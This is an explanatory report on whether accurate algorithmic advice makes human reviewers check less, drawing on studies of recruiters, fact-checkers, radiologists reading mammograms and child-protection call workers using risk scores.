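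## Recruiters: does more accurate advice reduce checking?

Judges often overrule a formula that predicts better than they do, but people who design human checks usually worry that reviewers may stop looking for errors if a system is nearly always right. One researcher tested this fairly directly by randomly giving recruiters more or less accurate advice and measuring how hard they worked.

### When a check is worth making

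A reviewer who sees an output can accept it or spend time checking it. Let e be the chance that the output is wrong, d the chance that a check finds and corrects the error, L the loss that a correction avoids, and c the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile if

e × d × L > c

In the 10,000 invented cases from the start of this report, the old method was wrong 10.1% of the time and the new method 4.56%. If a check costs £4 and catches half of all errors, and an error costs £100, then each check under the old method is worth 0.101 × 0.5 × £100 = £5.05, so the reviewer checks everything. Under the new method, a check is worth only £2.28, so the reviewer stops checking.

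| | Old method, everything checked | New method, nothing checked |
|---|---|---|
| Errors left in 9,900 ordinary cases | 495 | 396 |
| Errors left in 100 unusual cases | 10 | 60 |
| All errors left | 505 | 456 |
| Cost of errors and checks | £90,500 | £45,600 |

On these figures, the reviewer is right to stop checking, because checking every output of the new method would cost £40,000 and save £22,800. But people with unusual cases are now six times as likely to be left with an error.

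The calculation assumes that the reviewer can't tell beforehand which cases are unusual. If the reviewer could, a check would be worth £30 in an unusual case and £2 in an ordinary one.

Improving the system can also increase the total number of errors. Here, checking stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls below 8%. If the new method had been wrong in 7% of cases, the reviewer would have stopped checking and left 700 errors, compared with 505 under the old method with checks. Unchecked, the new method leaves fewer errors than that only if its error rate is below 5.05%.

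The reviewer may also use a different L from the person affected. If a reviewer bears only a fifth of the loss from an error, checking isn't worth the effort for the reviewer even under the old method. Checking can also introduce an error into a correct output. With the new method, a reviewer who wrongly changed one in 42 correct outputs would create as many errors as the checks removed.

### An experiment with 181 recruiters

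Dell'Acqua tested a similar model in the 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. In the model, a reviewer who makes an effort always finds the right answer. Useless advice does no harm because everyone ignores it and makes the effort, and perfect advice does no harm either. Errors occur when advice is good enough to follow but sometimes wrong.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform and paid them an average of about $40 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter judged 44 applications for a software engineering job and could choose any number of applicants to interview.

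Dell'Acqua built the applications from an OECD survey of adults that included a maths test. Recruiters were told to consider only maths ability. Interviewing someone was correct if their test score was above a set level, and rejecting them was correct if it was below. This makes it possible to judge every decision, including rejections, but the task is much narrower than real hiring.

Recruiters were randomly assigned to four groups of about 45. One group got no advice, and the others got advice from software that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time and were told how accurate it was. Everyone first judged 12 applications, four without advice and eight with their group's advice, if any, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The results come from the remaining 32 applications, on which recruiters got no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention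 check.

| Advice | Correct decisions | Advice followed | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | – | 20 |
| Right about 75% of the time | about 75.5% | 53% | 29–30 |
| Right about 85% of the time | about 74.5% | 74% | 19 |
| Right over 99% of the time | about 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters given the 85% accurate advice made slightly fewer correct decisions than those given the 75% accurate advice, but the gap could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5). Dell'Acqua also scored each decision from 1 to 10 by combining it with the recruiter's stated confidence. The 75% group scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference on the edge of statistical significance (p between 0.05 and 0.06).

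The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 75% advice spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% advice. But the 85% group took about as long as recruiters with no advice, so the worse advice seems to have made people work harder, rather than the better advice making them work less hard. The number of clicks, a measure of how much of each application a recruiter opened, hardly differed between the groups.

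### Too little checking or too many overrides?

In a critical blog post, *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) points out that recruiters given advice that was 85% accurate would have been right 85% of the time if they had always accepted it. The table implies that they overrode about 26 of every 100 recommendations, correcting about 8 errors and introducing about 18. Even the recruiters who had been told that their advice was almost always correct rejected 15% of it. Like most of the judges in the bail study, these recruiters lost accuracy by overriding the advice too often.

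The recruiters' 53% agreement with the 75%-accurate advice is puzzlingly low. If they had ignored the advice and been right 72% of the time, they would still have agreed with it in about 61% of cases, assuming their errors were unrelated to the software's. The 53% may therefore not be a simple count of matching decisions.

Collins also notes that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the percentage. They described the 85% software as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the 75% software as performing "well" with "some mistakes". The wording could have affected how hard people worked, although both groups also saw the software's performance in eight practice cases.

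Retellings have overstated the result. The 85% group did slightly better than the group with no advice, though not significantly so. Yet Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, quoted by Collins, says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. The HBS AI Institute, which is part of Harvard Business School and employs Dell'Acqua, described the results as "clear and striking" in *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* and still cites the study as a working paper. Collins called for a replication in 2024, but none seems to have appeared.

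### Operators of automatic systems

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this worry in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial control. Designers automate a task because people do it unreliably, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching a system where almost nothing happens, and they lose skills they rarely use. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

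In the model, the share of errors that checks catch (d) can fall along with the error rate (e). Suppose that after a year without practice, the reviewer's checks catch only 20% of errors instead of 50%. If the system then deteriorates to the old error rate of 10.1%, a check is worth £2.02, which is still less than it costs, so the service has lost checking as a safeguard.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe their earlier meta-analysis of 18 experiments on automation. While the automation worked, people performed better and had less to do as machines took over more of a task. But when it failed, people who had relied on more automation did worse than those who had relied on less. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The effect was strongest when the machine went from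 analysing information to choosing what to do.

Most of those experiments used students and simplified tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested expert operators in a full-scale nuclear control-room simulator and found no such trade-off. They concluded that the lumberjack effect was of little use to designers of complex systems.

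Wickens and colleagues replied that the simulated failure was in a valve, while the software guiding the operators kept working. One would expect good software to help with a broken valve. The study also had only eight crews in each condition, and the operators' own ratings suggested they felt less involved as automation increased. Both criticisms are reasonable, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect in real workplaces is still an open question.

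These studies varied how much of the task a machine did, whereas Dell'Acqua varied how often the machine was right. They are therefore only indirect evidence about the effect of accuracy, but more direct evidence about whether a service should show reviewers a score or a recommended decision.

### Less effort when the AI is confident

A reviewer who knows how certain an AI system is about each case can decide which cases to check. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 1,501 American adults to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each person judged 30 statements, could search the web, and earned more for accurate answers. They also saw, beside each statement, a calibrated estimate from the AI model GPT-4o of the chance that the statement was true.

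People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave a 100% chance that it was true than when it gave a 50% chance. This is roughly how people should divide their effort according to the model of checking. When the AI gave a 50% chance, people were right 62% of the time, so their effort improved on the AI's prediction. Spending less effort on confident cases reduced accuracy only slightly, and more precise information from the AI still improved decisions overall, in contrast to Dell'Acqua's finding.

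Participants still gave confident advice too little weight, as radiologists have in other research. When the AI gave a statement a 24% chance of being true, always answering "false" would have been right 76% of the time, but participants were right about 73% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to participants' overconfidence in their own information. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true.

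In a second experiment, the researchers compared five ways of dividing the work. The most accurate was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give the rest to people. Showing people the AI's estimate for their cases made almost no difference. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, the best division of work would be negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

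This approach depends on the AI being less confident in the cases it gets wrong. If it is just as confident about unusual cases as about ordinary ones, as in the example of the self-employed claimants, reviewers who use its confidence to decide what to check will skip both.

### Checking without finding the errors

Reviewers can also check often and still miss the errors that matter most. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an experiment with 292 people, mostly students in Zurich. Participants predicted how American school students had ranked in a national maths test, using nine facts about each student. They received a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. Some had to accept it, while others could change it.

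People who could change the recommendations did so 63% of the time, but their final predictions were off by an average of 18.0 percentile points, compared with 17.4 for people who could not change them. Those who could make changes altered 60% of the least accurate quarter of recommendations and 64% of the others. They also made smaller changes to the least accurate recommendations than to the others.

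The likely explanation is that the reviewers could not recognise the bad recommendations. They had the same nine facts as the model, and a large error occurs when a student does much better or worse than those facts suggest. They had no equivalent of the payslip that exposes a wrong benefit calculation, and they received no feedback to learn from. In terms of the model, d was close to zero for the worst errors, so more effort would not have helped.

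Sele and Chugunova did not vary the accuracy of the recommendations, so their experiment didn't test whether better advice makes people check less. It does show that frequent intervention is poor evidence of effective checking.

A high rate of agreement is also hard to interpret. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* cites research on RisCanvi, a system in Catalonia that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Its users agreed with it 96.8% of the time, although its hit rate was only 18%. This suggests that people may follow a system closely even when most of its warnings are wrong, but many of those agreements may have been correct, because the 96.8% includes prisoners rated as low risk. A low hit rate is normal when the outcome is rare.

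### Admissions officers and two conflicting scores

A field experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university found little sign that experienced admissions officers simply follow the score they are shown. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, built two models of similar accuracy that predicted each applicant's chance of admission as a score from 1 to 10. The two scores differed for 73% of applicants. Officers saw only one of the two, chosen at random.

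When the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, from about 4.0% to 4.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point, though a modest influence remains possible. Because so few applicants were admitted, a one-point rise would still increase the chance of admission by about a quarter.

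The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university presented the score as a rough guide to where they should focus. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the officers ignored the score or used it while allowing for some error. They also can't tell whether the officers decided well, because the models predicted the university's own past choices and there was no separate correct answer. The two models were about equally accurate, so the experiment doesn't test whether officers would check less with a more accurate one.

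### When less checking is reasonable

There is reasonable evidence that people follow advice more, and spend less time on it, when it is more accurate or more confident. There is only weak evidence that this makes their final decisions worse than less accurate advice would. It comes mainly from Dell'Acqua's experiment, which found no significant difference in the share of correct decisions. Both the recruiters and the fact-checkers would have done better if they had accepted good advice more often.

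Checking less is therefore often a sensible response to a more accurate system. But when a service decides how much to check, it should consider the harm an error does to the person affected as well as the work checking creates for its staff. In the invented example, checking every output of the new method is worthwhile if an error costs more than about £175. Wrongly stopping someone's benefits could easily cost them that much.

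A service that cuts back on checking also needs another way to learn when the error rate changes. Checking a random sample is enough to estimate the overall rate, but a sample of 500 of the 10,000 invented cases would contain only about five unusual ones. If staff can recognise the unusual cases beforehand, they should check all 100. That would cost £400 and correct about 30 errors, while the same money spent on ordinary cases would correct about two.

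## Medical scans: rare disease and wrong advice from good software

A service must recognise its unusual cases before it can check them, and recognising them is the main task in breast screening. Three or four in every 1,000 women screened in North America have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. A missed cancer may grow for years before the next scan, while a false positive means further tests and anxiety for a healthy woman.

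In a large randomised trial, screening improved when radiologists worked with AI software. In smaller experiments, radiologists often missed cancers that the software had missed, even ones they would have spotted alone. Both findings can be true because the trial counted every cancer, while the experiments focused on cases the software got wrong.

### Two readers for every scan

Many screening programmes use double reading, in which two specialists judge each mammogram (a breast X-ray) separately. In Sweden, if either reader sees something suspicious, two radiologists discuss the scan and decide whether to call the woman back for tests, as Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) explain in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*. The UK has a similar step, called arbitration.

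Double reading takes a lot of labour. A radiologist may read hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

Software can save some of this work by replacing the second reader or by choosing which scans need one. It can also mark suspicious spots. The marks can help a reader find a cancer, but a reader who sees them no longer gives a fully independent opinion.

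### The Swedish trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with software or ordinary double reading. The software scored each scan from 1 to 10 and helped readers detect suspicious areas. Scans that scored 10 got two readers and the rest got one, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

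| | With software | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Healthy women called back | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The first row comes from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis. The other rows come from the trial's final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The software also cut the number of readings by 44%, which implies that only about one scan in eight got a second reader.

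Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled scan. If the software had made readers careless, more of these cancers should have appeared. The researchers set out to show that the rate was at most 20% higher with software. It was 12% lower, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. So the trial met its goal, but it did not establish that software reduces interval cancers.

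The increase in cancers found at screening is much larger than the fall in interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports about 53,000 women in each group, so the rates imply about 75 more cancers found at screening and about 11 fewer interval cancers. Even the most favourable figure in the plausible range would mean only about 33 fewer. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been found before the next screening round. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have harmed the woman. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or such overdiagnosis.

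Software also helped screen women with extremely dense breasts, whose scans are hard to read. Screening found 71.1% of cancers in this group with software and 60% without it, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Detection did not improve for cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue.

This is strong evidence that the new method as a whole works better than the old one. But the trial changed both the number of readers and what they saw, so it can't show how much each change contributed.

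### Correct flags that people overrule

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested software as a replacement for the second reader on past scans from two London screening centres. Of the 50,000 women initially included, 45,602 had usable records. Pairs drawn from a group of 22 readers arbitrated the disputed cases. At one centre, they arbitrated every case that either reader or the software had flagged. The final decisions were about as accurate as those from two human readers with arbitration.

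The records covered more than three years, so the researchers knew which women later turned out to have cancer. Before arbitration, the software or the human reader paired with it had flagged 32.4% of the later interval cancers, compared with 15.4% for two human readers. After arbitration, those shares fell to 8.8% and 5.9%. The software had picked up signs of many of these cancers, but the arbiters had dismissed them.

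Yet the arbiters were usually right. The published percentages imply that, in the group with software, arbitration spared about 3,900 healthy women a callback and cancelled about 117 correct callbacks. On those numbers, calling back every woman whose case went to arbitration would have been better only if a delayed diagnosis is more than about 33 times as harmful as a needless callback.

Some of the dismissed flags were also less accurate than they seem. Arbiters overruled the software's correct flags for 84 women whose cancer had a known location. In 36 of these cases, the software had failed to mark the right place. An arbiter who examined the marked spot and saw no cancer there was correct about that spot, but the woman had cancer elsewhere.

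### Readers given wrong advice

In the best-known experiment on wrong advice, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram was shown with a suggestion supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

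| Radiologists | Correct ratings after right advice | Correct ratings after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The comparison is between right and wrong advice, so some of the gap may exist because right advice helped. The inexperienced radiologists also overrode about a fifth of the correct suggestions. Overall, they were right on about 62% of the 40 scans, while accepting every suggestion would have made them right on 70%. They followed bad advice too often and also lost accuracy by overriding good advice, as the recruiters did.

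The setting was highly artificial. Researchers had invented the suggestions, no patient's care depended on the ratings, and 30% of the suggestions were wrong, which Sánchez considers far above the rate for software in clinical use. The experiment shows that even very experienced radiologists can be misled, but not how often this happens in practice. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

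*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used real software and its real mistakes. Ten readers from the UK's screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and then again with software six weeks later. Of the 14 cancers that the software missed, readers caught a median of 71% unaided and 39% with the software.

False alarms had no such effect. Of 14 healthy scans that the software had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared a median of 21% unaided and 39% with the software. A reader can examine a marked spot and decide that it is harmless, but has to search the whole image to find something the software missed.

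Eye-tracking gave some support to this explanation. On the missed cancers, readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points a second with the software and 0.47 without it. This small difference does not prove that reduced searching caused the misses. The study was also small, and the software was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, an even higher share than in the 2023 experiment. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the readers had little experience with such software.

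The software can still improve screening overall. If it missed 10 of every 100 cancers, readers who behaved as in this study would find about seven of those ten unaided and about four with the software, a loss of about three. Finding more than three extra cancers among the other 90 with the software's help would outweigh that loss. The totals in the Swedish trial already include any losses of this kind.

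### Searching for something rare

People who read scans would miss some cancers even without software to reassure them, partly because cancer is rare. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are uncommon, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an early experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when a target was present half the time, 16% when it was present 10% of the time, and 30% when it was present 1% of the time.

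As targets become rarer, each one is more likely to be missed, but misses make up a smaller share of all searches. At those rates, 1,000 searches produce 35 misses when half contain a target and three when 1% do. The overall error rate can therefore be very low even when nearly a third of the targets are missed.

Some of this may be a sensible response. Suppose a certain shadow is ten times as common in scans with cancer as in healthy ones. A scan with that shadow has a 91% chance of showing cancer if half of all scans do, but only about a 4% chance if four in 1,000 do. A reader should be slower to call a woman back in the second case, even though the images look the same. But some psychologists have suggested that people may also end the search too soon or respond "nothing there" out of habit.

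In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether working radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they added 50 scans with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of an urban hospital, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 scans in a session where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

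Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found a similar difference in Sweden. They had different radiologists reread 758 old screening scans, half from women who had cancer. The original readers had found 61% of the cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. The new readers found 81% but cleared only 67%. Because the readers were different, rarity may not explain the whole gap, but the pattern fits a shift in the threshold for flagging a scan better than a loss of attention.

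The new readers then went through the scans again with software set up for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. Their errors fell from 196 to 148, or from 26% of all cases to 20%. But missed cancers rose from 72 to 95, because the software made readers more willing to clear a scan. They found 16 cancers they had missed before but dismissed 39 they had found. They were more likely to change their minds wrongly when the signs were subtle, such as a slight distortion of the tissue, than when they were clear, such as tiny calcium deposits.

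Sorting scans by risk also changes how often each reader sees cancer. Suppose 40 of 10,000 women have cancer. In the study of software versions, the version used in the Swedish trial gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that screening had found. If one scan in eight gets that score, readers of those scans see a cancer about once in 36 scans, while readers of the rest see one about once in 1,750 and have no second reader to catch a miss. The Swedish result suggests that the benefits outweighed this risk, but a programme should still track what single readers miss.

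The low-prevalence effect should also apply to the software's mistakes, so readers would catch a smaller share of them as they become rarer. None of these studies tested that prediction by changing how often the software was wrong.

### Good advice that radiologists undervalue

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists can also give software too little weight. In their experiment, 227 radiologists judged chest X-rays from Stanford's hospitals, sometimes with an AI system's estimate of the chance that a condition was present and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists, since many chest conditions have no definitive test.

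The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its estimates, they moved their own closer to the system's, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history did improve their accuracy slightly. The system was not given that history, so the radiologists had useful information to add.

The average combined gains in some cases with losses in others. Radiologists did better when the system predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent and worse when its prediction was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the system's estimate too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated the two as independent evidence even though both were based on the same X-ray.

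Here is how the second mistake can do harm. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who notices a faint shadow puts the chance at 20%. The AI system says 50%. A radiologist who takes this as independent evidence combines the two like this:

new odds = own odds × (AI odds / average odds) = (1/4) × (1 / (1/9)) = 9/4

Odds of 9 to 4 are a 69% chance, which is higher than either estimate. If the AI system's estimate was based on the same shadow, the radiologist has counted it twice. Double counting can leave people worse off than with no advice, whereas giving the system too little weight would only reduce the benefit of good advice.

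In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Moehring says the fact-checkers in the experiment described earlier mainly overrated their own information, whereas the radiologists judged theirs about right but underrated the AI system. Agarwal and colleagues found that it was usually better to give an X-ray case to the radiologist or the AI system alone than to have the radiologist decide with the system's help.

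### Why the experiments disagree

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists benefited from a confident all-clear from software, while Taib and colleagues found that an all-clear made them miss cancers. The choice of cases explains much of the difference. Looking less closely after an all-clear helps on average if the software is nearly always right, but Taib's group deliberately collected cases where it was wrong.

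The form of the advice also affects how readers check it. They can quickly check a mark on an image, but a probability for the whole image doesn't show them where to look. Marks also direct their attention. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) describes a study in which software improved accuracy and helped readers focus on suspicious areas. This is useful if the cancer is in one of those areas, but it may leave less attention for the rest of the image.

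Experience seems to protect readers better against false alarms than against misses. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a small test in which software falsely flagged aneurysms, which are bulges in brain arteries. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as normal without the software and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal both times. But the readers in the British study who overlooked cancers the software had missed were also experienced.

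Evidence from everyday use is harder to interpret because the right answer is often unknown. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at an American health system whose software looked for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the software's flags in the first year and 12% by the second.

The radiologists may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it properly. Suppose it flags 100 scans a year and radiologists reject 18 fewer of those flags than before. If those 18 patients have clots, the radiologists have improved, but if not, 18 people may get blood thinners they don't need. The researchers could not tell which was happening. Death rates were roughly unchanged, but they are too coarse a measure to show it.

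### Skill without the software

The clearest evidence that doctors may lose skill comes from colonoscopy, where they look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which software raised the share of patients found to have at least one adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors performed without such software after getting used to it. They compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after, 1,443 in total, done by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The plausible range for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

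The main objection is that the comparison between the two periods was not randomized. Sánchez notes that differences between the patients, the season or some other trend may have affected the results. The fall remained after statistical adjustment, but adjustment can account only for differences that the researchers recorded. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss lasts. Sánchez's search found no other study that measured the effect directly, so there is little basis for extending the finding to radiologists.

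Even if the loss is real, patients may be better off at a clinic where the software is always running. The loss would harm patients whose doctors work without the software, and perhaps those whose growths it fails to mark. A clinic could check for the loss by having its doctors perform a few randomly chosen procedures unaided each month and tracking how many adenomas they find, though some patients would then go without the software's help.

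## Child protection calls: workers who overrule the score

At a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania, a fault gave some families the wrong risk score. Workers there still often investigated families in danger whose scores were too low. By contrast, radiologists in the mammography experiments often overlooked cancers that their software had missed, and most of the bail judges who overruled a formula did worse than the formula.

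### From a phone call to a score

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has 1.2 million people. When a teacher, doctor or neighbour reports concern about a child, state staff first classify the report. By law, the county must investigate every allegation of abuse. For other reports, mostly of neglect, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator to the home (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*). Missing a case can leave a child in danger, while a needless investigation can frighten a family and intrude on their lives.

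Until August 2016, call workers made this decision without a score. They could look up each family in a county database, but they had little guidance on how to use it, and the county could not tell whether they had looked. The workers also never learned what happened to the families, so they had little chance to improve.

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool produces a score from 1 to 20 using county records on earlier child-protection reports, criminal justice, public benefits and mental health care. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the original version, which had two models. One estimated the chance that the authorities would remove the child from home, and the other estimated the chance that someone would report the child again. The worker saw the highest score that either model gave to any child in the family. A second version, introduced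 in December 2018, changed the target variable, and the tool now predicts removal, according to *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019).

In the original version of the tool, a removal score of 18 or more flagged the family for a "mandatory" investigation, but a worker could close the case without one if a supervisor approved. At lower scores, workers could recommend either course. The current version also recommends investigation by default at the highest scores, and supervisors can overrule it.

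### A fault in the scores

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that its database had been wrongly returning zeros for some facts. A family with several earlier reports could therefore look as if it had none. The county disclosed the fault, which let researchers study how workers respond to wrong scores in real cases.

De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated each family's correct score and compared it with the one the worker saw. They studied reports from August 2016 to December 2017, leaving out those that workers had no choice about. If workers had only followed the score, they would have investigated families with the same displayed score at the same rate, whether it was right or wrong. For displayed scores of 11 to 15, the rates for right and wrong scores were very different.

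| Displayed score of 11–15 | Share investigated | Share of investigated cases accepted for services |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | almost 60% | more than 50% |
| Correct or too high | about 30% | 15% |

Accepting a case for services means the investigator found enough concern to open one. The last column therefore suggests that many of the extra investigations were justified. Workers investigated about the same share of families who should have been flagged whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

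Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the families flagged by mistake, compared with 66% of all flagged families. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in a later, longer paper with the same main title, counted only 41 wrongly flagged cases, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers also found weak evidence that a wrong flag made an investigation more likely than no flag would have. That would be automation bias, and the need for a supervisor's approval may have contributed to it.

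Most displayed scores were equal or close to the correct ones, and Fogliato and colleagues report that only 10% were off by more than five points. A family that should have scored 19 might have been given a 16, which would still have worried a call worker.

The fault depended partly on what was in a family's record, so families with scores that were too low may have been in more danger than other families with the same corrected score. Workers may have responded to that danger without suspecting that the score was wrong. The study therefore supports the claim that workers used information besides the score more strongly than the claim that they could recognise a faulty score. It also can't show how many of the families the county did not investigate needed help.

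Alexandra Chouldechova, one of the researchers, and Rhema Vaithianathan, who helped build the tool, had previously written about it in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making*.

### Why workers could correct the scores

The fault affected the data used to calculate the score but not the records that workers could read. A worker who saw a low score could still find the earlier reports in the database, and also knew what the caller had said. Unlike a radiologist searching an unmarked scan, a call worker does not need a high score to notice that a caller has described a neglected child.

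This information helped only because workers could act on it. If the county had acted on the score alone, a false zero in the database could have stopped an investigation without anyone being able to object. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore recommend letting workers overrule the score.

Training probably mattered too, since many workers had learned to judge cases before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior workers who had made decisions before the tool arrived. Following the score more closely improves decisions when the score is right, but staff may become less able to correct wrong scores as senior workers leave.

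The tool did not explain its scores. If it had listed the facts behind each score, workers might have noticed the false zeros, or they might have trusted the list and stopped checking the database. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test which was more likely.

### Did the scores protect children?

After workers began using the Allegheny tool, they investigated about the same share of reports, roughly 45%, but chose different families. In the highest risk group, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. The share of investigated cases accepted for services rose from 18% to 21%. These are before-and-after comparisons, so something other than the tool may explain the changes. The agency decides which cases to accept for services, so that share doesn't measure children's safety.

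A randomised trial in Colorado used hospital records instead. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied 4,681 children in a large county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers decided which reports to investigate. For about half of households, chosen at random, they could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal within two years. Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics had built the tool. The centre also supplied the scores and random assignments, and Grimon and Mills did the evaluation.

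Later hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower with the score, at about 132 per 1,000 children compared with about 166 without it (p = 0.068). The plausible range runs from a 43% reduction to a 2% increase. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was also lower, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had registered the six measures in advance, but not the method of combining them. They found no clear change in removals or new reports, though the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

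The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores, not by following the score. They investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they could see the scores, and seeing the scores did not make them investigate high-scoring children more often. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team could see the score, compared with 6% when it could not. When teams could see the score, the children they decided not to investigate also had fewer worrying hospital visits afterwards, although that result was only marginally significant.

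Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised a family's history and left the team more time for the new allegation, which the model did not use. Teams with the score were more likely to mention siblings or custody in their notes and to use words such as "new" and "prior". The benefits were concentrated in the half of reports where the notes expressed uncertainty. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because seeing any number might have reminded a team to think about the family's past.

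A high score also doesn't mean that another visit will help. In the Colorado county, the agency had investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the previous year. A team may reasonably give priority to a child with a lower score whose situation has just changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone, but this comparison depends on modelling because the score alone didn't decide any family's case in the trial.

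In another randomised trial, decisions did move towards the score. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors decided which cases needed closer attention. Access to a score led to more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for others. Later reports of maltreatment also fell, perhaps partly because children in foster care no longer lived with the parents who had been reported.

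### Racial gaps in Allegheny

More than half of child-protection reports in Allegheny County involve a Black child, although only 13.5% of residents are Black. Before the county introduced the tool, call workers were 11 percentage points more likely to send an investigator for a report involving a Black child than for one involving a white child. Among families with the same score, the gap was 6 points.

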